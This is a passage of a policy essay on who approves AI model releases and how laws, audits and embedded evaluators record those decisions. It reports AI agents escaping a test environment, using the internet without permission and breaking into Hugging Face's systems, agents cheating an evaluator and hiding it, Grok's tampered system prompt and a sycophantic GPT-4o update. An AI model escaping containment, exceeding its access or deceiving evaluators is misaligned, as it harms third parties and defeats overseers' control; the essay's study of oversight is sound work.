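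OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The Sunday change was itself a release, and staff had to approve it in a hurry. OpenAI does not identify who approved it either.

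Some OpenAI staff commented publicly under their own names. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. It also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who attributed unintended effects to the system prompt the update launched with. OpenAI's own account focuses on training. An approval record that identified both the model and its system prompt would make it easier to test these explanations separately.

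A fuller record could also show whether the approver had read the testers' comments or only a summary, and whether anyone had suggested a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", and to block a launch over testers' impressions even if users like the new version. It has not promised to publish these approvals or name the approver. The best evidence that the promise has changed anything would be a launch postponed because testers were uneasy.

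### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said that the change violated its policies and that the person had bypassed its review process for such changes.

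By xAI's account, nobody with the proper authority had approved the change. The company did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review. It had said slightly more that February, when users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

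"Unauthorised" can describe a change that an employee made alone, or one that a senior person asked for and the company later disowned. xAI almost certainly has a system log of which account altered the prompt. To tell which of these happened, an investigator would also need to know whether anyone had asked for the change and who was supposed to review it.

After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Outsiders could see from the published prompts that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it removed this line after the messages appeared. But xAI attributed the episode to outdated code elsewhere in the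 system, which had been active for 16 hours. The published prompts therefore showed only part of what determined Grok's answers, and they didn't show who had approved any of it.

### Who allowed the 2026 tests to continue

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not intend the break-in and nobody approved it, so the questions are who authorised the test conditions and who was responsible for acting on the early warnings.

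In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what they could do. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has not made clear whether someone decided to leave these tests unmonitored or nobody considered the question.

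More is known about the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's technical report, and The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based partly on messages its reporters saw.

| When | Warning | Who received it | What they did | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees wrote that staff were not monitoring models properly during tests | Top executives | Replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time | Messages seen by The New York Times |
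| Late May | Agents were communicating and using the internet without permission | An internal team | Did not make its significance clear to those who later led the response | Admitted by OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity | On-call staff | Decided that the test need not stop | OpenAI's report, via Axios |
| 5 July | Agents had caused an outage | Security team | Fixed the weaknesses it knew about, after which the tests resumed | Admitted by OpenAI |
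| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity | Security staff | Investigated, began to stop the tests and traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents the next day | Admitted by OpenAI |

The leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not understand what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. A short record of that decision would show what the approver knew. A question on the approval form about earlier signs of the same behaviour might also have prompted someone to ask the team that had seen them.

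OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter post on 26 August. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". The post's wording is closer to an admission of fault, but it does not assign the fault to anyone.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. But that period excluded the May sightings and the 27 June decision, so the outside review left out some of the most important human choices.

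Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that about two months passed between the first signs and an understanding of them, and suggest that companies record such delays routinely. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had done the opposite, letting the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

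After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic traced three cases to Irregular, the testing contractor whose misconfiguration also gave OpenAI's models internet access. Meta had a similar case with Irregular. Irregular says it has fixed the problems and is developing new standards for safe testing.

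Somebody at Anthropic presumably agreed to let Irregular run the tests. It matters whether that person had anyone check the isolation or just accepted the contractor's assurance. A British regulator fined Carlos Abarca over much the same issue after TSB's failed IT migration, even though the supplier had made many of the mistakes.

### Lawsuits that name Sam Altman

Companies seldom identify who approved a release, but several lawsuits name Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI. In California, executives generally have to have taken part in a company's wrong or authorised it to be liable, and their position alone is not enough. This helps explain why so many of the complaints use the word "personally".

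The most specific allegation concerns the first release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the update that flattered users. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman, under pressure from competitors, "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of safety testing into one week. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over a death, also alleges that he overruled his staff.

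In 2024, an OpenAI representative gave reporters a different account, saying that top executives had fully supported the team that tests for severe risks (Sun Journal). The representative had realised that time would be short and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders to launch an earlier version if the tests found anything alarming. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can rush its tests and still have a fallback. A court deciding whether Altman overruled the safety team would need to know whether the team had recommended waiting. A dated recommendation, with his reply, would be the best evidence for either side.

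The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, have sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court. Their *First Amended Complaint* also lists ten "John Doe" employees, whose names the family does not yet know. It alleges that these employees took part in or authorised the decision to release GPT-4o early. An approval record could supply their names, and it might also show that Altman did not make the decision.

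OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said in a November 2025 filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI and Altman later supported a request to coordinate several such cases in California, and Raine's father opposed it, according to *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

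In another case, Emily Lyons, who administers Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother, and that OpenAI and Altman are liable for the killing. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to one in a state court, but a federal judge let it proceed (Courthouse News). The judge ruled on which courts should hear the dispute, not on whether Altman did anything wrong.

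State governments have also begun to name Sam Altman in lawsuits. In June 2026, Florida brought a ten-count consumer protection suit that seeks to hold him personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT. The allegation covers almost everything a chief executive might do, and evidence about particular decisions would make it much stronger. Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman over similar concerns (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

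None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on Altman's own liability, and some may never produce one. In the Raine case, OpenAI disputes causation. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A court that accepted either defence could dismiss the claim without asking who had approved the model.

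In the main suit over the 2026 test incidents, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a California court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) to change how they behave. The suit names no executives, and the organisations can seek such an order without first establishing which employee let a test continue.

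## What laws and outside reviewers require frontier developers to record

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now make parts of the companies' release policies mandatory. The laws differ in how much they would reveal about a particular release decision.

Suppose a developer called Halden, with annual revenue of $5 billion, plans to launch a model in February 2027. Its safety team hasn't finished testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and asks for another month. The chief executive refuses and launches on time. An investigator would want to know who decided and why, whether Halden had to keep a record of the team's request, who outside the company could see it, and what would happen if Halden lied about it.

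### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, as kept by AGORA, requires Halden to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. At launch, Halden must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

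Neither document has to identify the chief executive as the person who decided, or give his reasons. Halden could report its test results accurately and leave out the team's request. But it could not claim the team had supported the launch, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined.

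SB 53 requires Halden to keep records only when it redacts part of a document that the law makes it publish, in which case it must keep the full text for five years. The safety team's email was never part of such a document, so SB 53 would let Halden delete it. Other laws might still require Halden to keep the email, for example if it expected a lawsuit.

State officials see a little more than the public, because large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill required developers to publish these assessments. Late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation (California Legislature). Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. Halden earns $1 million in less than two hours, so bad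 publicity would probably concern it more than the fine.

A large developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework. If Halden's framework promised that the chief executive would answer the safety team in writing before a launch, his failure to answer would be a violation. It would not be one if the framework left everything to his discretion. The law makes promises more credible but gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Halden could also weaken its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

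SB 53 comes closest to requiring a record of dissent in its rules on whistleblowers. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The company must update the person every month on its investigation, and every quarter it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Most company policies promise less of a response. But the danger has to be catastrophic, which means roughly that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The concern of the OpenAI testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off would not have qualified. Legislators also removed contractors from the new protections, so staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular would have to rely on other laws.

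### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The final text closely follows California's law, including its rules on false statements and redacted material. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The state attorney general can sue, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive reports and write further rules.

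New York, unlike California, requires names. Under the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), Halden must file a statement listing its main owners and three people who will receive official inquiries. Those three could be lawyers who had never heard of the model, and the statement would not identify who approved the launch. The office may add reporting requirements that it thinks would help safety and transparency, so it could perhaps ask for the approver's name later.

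Another clause preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person, organisation or factor was responsible for a harm. Halden might argue, perhaps correctly, that a customer was responsible because they had removed a safeguard. A dated approval record would help a court decide who was responsible, but the Act doesn't require one.

The two states also differ on how quickly developers must report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days after discovery, while New York allows 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours in both states.

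Most kinds of incident in this category involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused none of these. The remaining kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a UN panel's finding that OpenAI's agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. That could fit the definition, but the company's lawyers could argue that the risk had not materially risen. Even if the incident were reportable, the company would not have to tell the state who had let the tests continue.

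### The audits that legislators dropped

An outside auditor could check whether Halden followed its framework. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, delayed until 2030 to give a young industry time to grow (California State Assembly). The final law requires only that a company describe how it uses third parties.

New York's final law has no audit requirement either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit in the version signed in December 2025, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators had removed that requirement by then.

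Another California bill, SB 813, would have private bodies verify AI models. Its original 2025 version would have let the attorney general choose these bodies and given the developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. That protection would have given Halden a strong reason to seek a certificate, but the certificate would not necessarily have shown who chose to release the model.

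### Europe's demand for a written justification

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Halden, 3 per cent would be $150 million. The Commission can also fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

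Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models, and comes closer to requiring an approval record than either American law. Halden would have to set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if the model met them. It would then send the Commission a Model Report that includes:

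- a detailed justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

The code doesn't specifically require companies to report dissent, but Halden could hardly give an honest account of its decision without mentioning the team's request for another month. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full one up to 15 business days later, so it could write some of its reasons after launch.

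The code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk among people who own it, people who monitor it, and people who oversee both. According to Gomez and colleagues, someone must also be responsible for checking whether the whole process works and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code specifies roles rather than named people, but a signatory must keep track of the key decisions in its risk management and retain its technical documentation for at least ten years after a model reaches the market. The Commission could use those records to find out who held each role in February 2027, while the public would get a summary at most.

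According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to demand records of the most important human decisions, including who restarted OpenAI's tests after the outage on 5 July.

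### Washington's pledges and reviews

The US has relied more on agreements with companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) recounts that several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an evaluator does not determine what the evaluator may see, and a company can fulfill it without showing anyone how it approved a release.

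An executive order has also created a federal review of models before release. This review adds an official's judgement to the company's, and developers need to record the two separately. The record should identify the official, the version examined, and whether the official had the power to object or only to advise. Otherwise, a company could later present an official's silence as the government's approval. The security rules for federal computer systems are a good precedent because they require an authorising official to personally sign to accept the risk.

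None of these laws requires developers to record whether a person, rather than an AI, made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers expect AI to run the whole research process by 2027 or 2028. They want a federal centre for AI standards to write a minimum standard for reporting how far companies have handed decisions to AI agents. Companies could report directly to the government or in the documents that state laws already require. Adding a line to an existing report would take little work, and a false statement there might break the law.

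### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could verify that it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Six staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

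METR will publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive details. Readers then have to trust that nothing important was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, addresses this problem by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The outside reader of a confidential approval record could make a similar statement about the public summary.

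Working inside the company should let METR see things that a document leaves out. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text and other materials, but Anthropic had written the report. An evaluator with broad internal access could check whether the chief executive had read his staff's criticisms before approving the report. METR's published work has mostly assessed how dangerous the models are, so METR may not choose to spend time on this.

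OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
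- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell readers what it wasn't allowed to examine.

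NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. Apollo and Transluce will study models and tests, so they would not necessarily find out if Altman overruled his Safety Advisory Group during the pilot.

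None of these arrangements appears to let a reviewer stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that outsiders at most laboratories can only ask, warn or publish. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses the social ties. The comparison with banks is misleading here because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners for reaching conclusions it dislikes.

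Gyges probably underrates the threat of publication. Anthropic could end METR's access, but it would have to explain why to customers, regulators and its own staff. That would be a real deterrent, though perhaps not enough to stop a company that thought the launch was worth billions.

Outside evaluators may also be paid by the company they examine. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold shares in that company or depend on it financially, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the work may be keen to keep the contract.

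### An internal audit of dissent

A company could also have its own auditors examine its approvals. Internal auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board rather than to the managers they check. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a frontier developer appoint a chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists and give each only the information they need.

To find out how a company treats dissent, auditors would match each release in its system logs to an approval record and then to any objections from staff. Suppose they find 12 releases at Halden in a year, with recorded objections to five. The decision-maker replied before the launch in three cases and a week after it in the fourth, and nobody replied in the fifth. The auditors would report the last two cases to the board, even if both releases had turned out well. They would also check a few releases with no recorded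 objections and ask the staff involved whether they had raised any.

Audits like this should be relatively cheap. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of a company's governance lower on cost and disruption than audits of its models. Governance audit results also stay valid for longer, because committees and decision rights change more slowly than models. An auditor who doesn't understand biology can still notice that nobody answered a biologist's warning, but she would need help to judge whether an answer was good.

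A serious objection to annual audits is that major releases happen more often than once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers make one about every 110 days. A company could therefore approve three major releases in the same faulty way before anyone reported the fault. Auditing each approval before launch would solve this, but it would slow every release and involve auditors in decisions they later had to judge.

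Keeping auditors independent is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, who doubted that auditors could remain independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Reporting to the board helps only if the board wants to hear bad news. Fear of lawsuits might also lead staff to avoid putting warnings in writing. Auditors would then find less dissent each year, and the company would appear to be improving.

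### A supervisor who can stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the outside supervisor who reads the approval records to be able to stop a company as well as criticise it. The company would not pay the supervisor and could not give it orders. They propose introducing this in three stages. First, a developer would publish who holds which powers, a step it could take alone. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and eventually a law would make this binding. They point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks.

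A narrow power to halt launches would be easier to defend than a general right to block unsafe models. At Halden, the supervisor might be able to halt a launch if the approval record was missing, if the safety team's objection had no reply, or if the version being launched differed from the approved one. Someone could check each of these in an hour. The chief executive would have to explain in writing why he thought another month of testing wasn't worthwhile, but the supervisor would not have to decide whether he was right.

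New York requires large developers to share the running costs of the state's new office, and they cannot choose a different one. They also may not deploy a model in the state without a current disclosure statement. However, the office can't block a release because it looks dangerous, and the fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day.

There are several good arguments against giving a supervisor more power than this:

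- **Competition.** A company that accepts a supervisor can lose ground to one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no laboratory can slow the others, which is why they ask only for publication at first.
- **Excessive caution.** Like the Indian loan officers who feared corruption inquiries, a supervisor could expect more blame for allowing a harmful model than for delaying a useful one.
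- **Shifted responsibility.** Executives may take less care if they can say afterwards that the supervisor let the release go ahead.
- **Speed.** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems within days. A supervisor who reads records every week would have arrived too late, and one with instant access to everything would be an attractive target for spies.

A contract would also leave the weakness Gyges sees in METR's position, since a company could decline to renew it. A law would remove that weakness, but it would give a new body great power over an industry that few outsiders understand. Testing the narrow version first, with a fixed deadline for the supervisor to act and a public reason for each stop, would provide some evidence of how serious the other objections are.

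The paper also recommends that each developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one, to show whether checking keeps up with development. Halden's figures would have shown that it launched before its safety team had finished checking.

### How these duties compare with older ones

Of the regimes below, only the American device rules require a signature from the person who approved a particular product. Europe's code calls for the fullest explanation of why a company went ahead. American bank guidance recommends much of what an approval record should contain, but it is not binding. British banks must name an executive responsible for each area.

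| | California and New York | EU code for AI | US banks | US device makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | None for a release; New York requires three contacts | Roles, not names | Guidance recommends identifying who is responsible | Whoever approves the design signs and dates it |
| Written reason for going ahead | Not required | Detailed justification | Guidance recommends documenting models and their validation | Test results and conclusions |
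| How long to keep records | Five years, for redacted material | At least ten years | No period in the model guidance | The device's lifetime, and at least two years |
| Outside access | Summaries and incident reports go to the state | Model Report goes to the Commission | Examiners can inspect records | FDA can inspect records |
| Penalty for false statements | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Knowingly falsifying bank records can be a crime | Knowingly lying to the FDA can be a crime |
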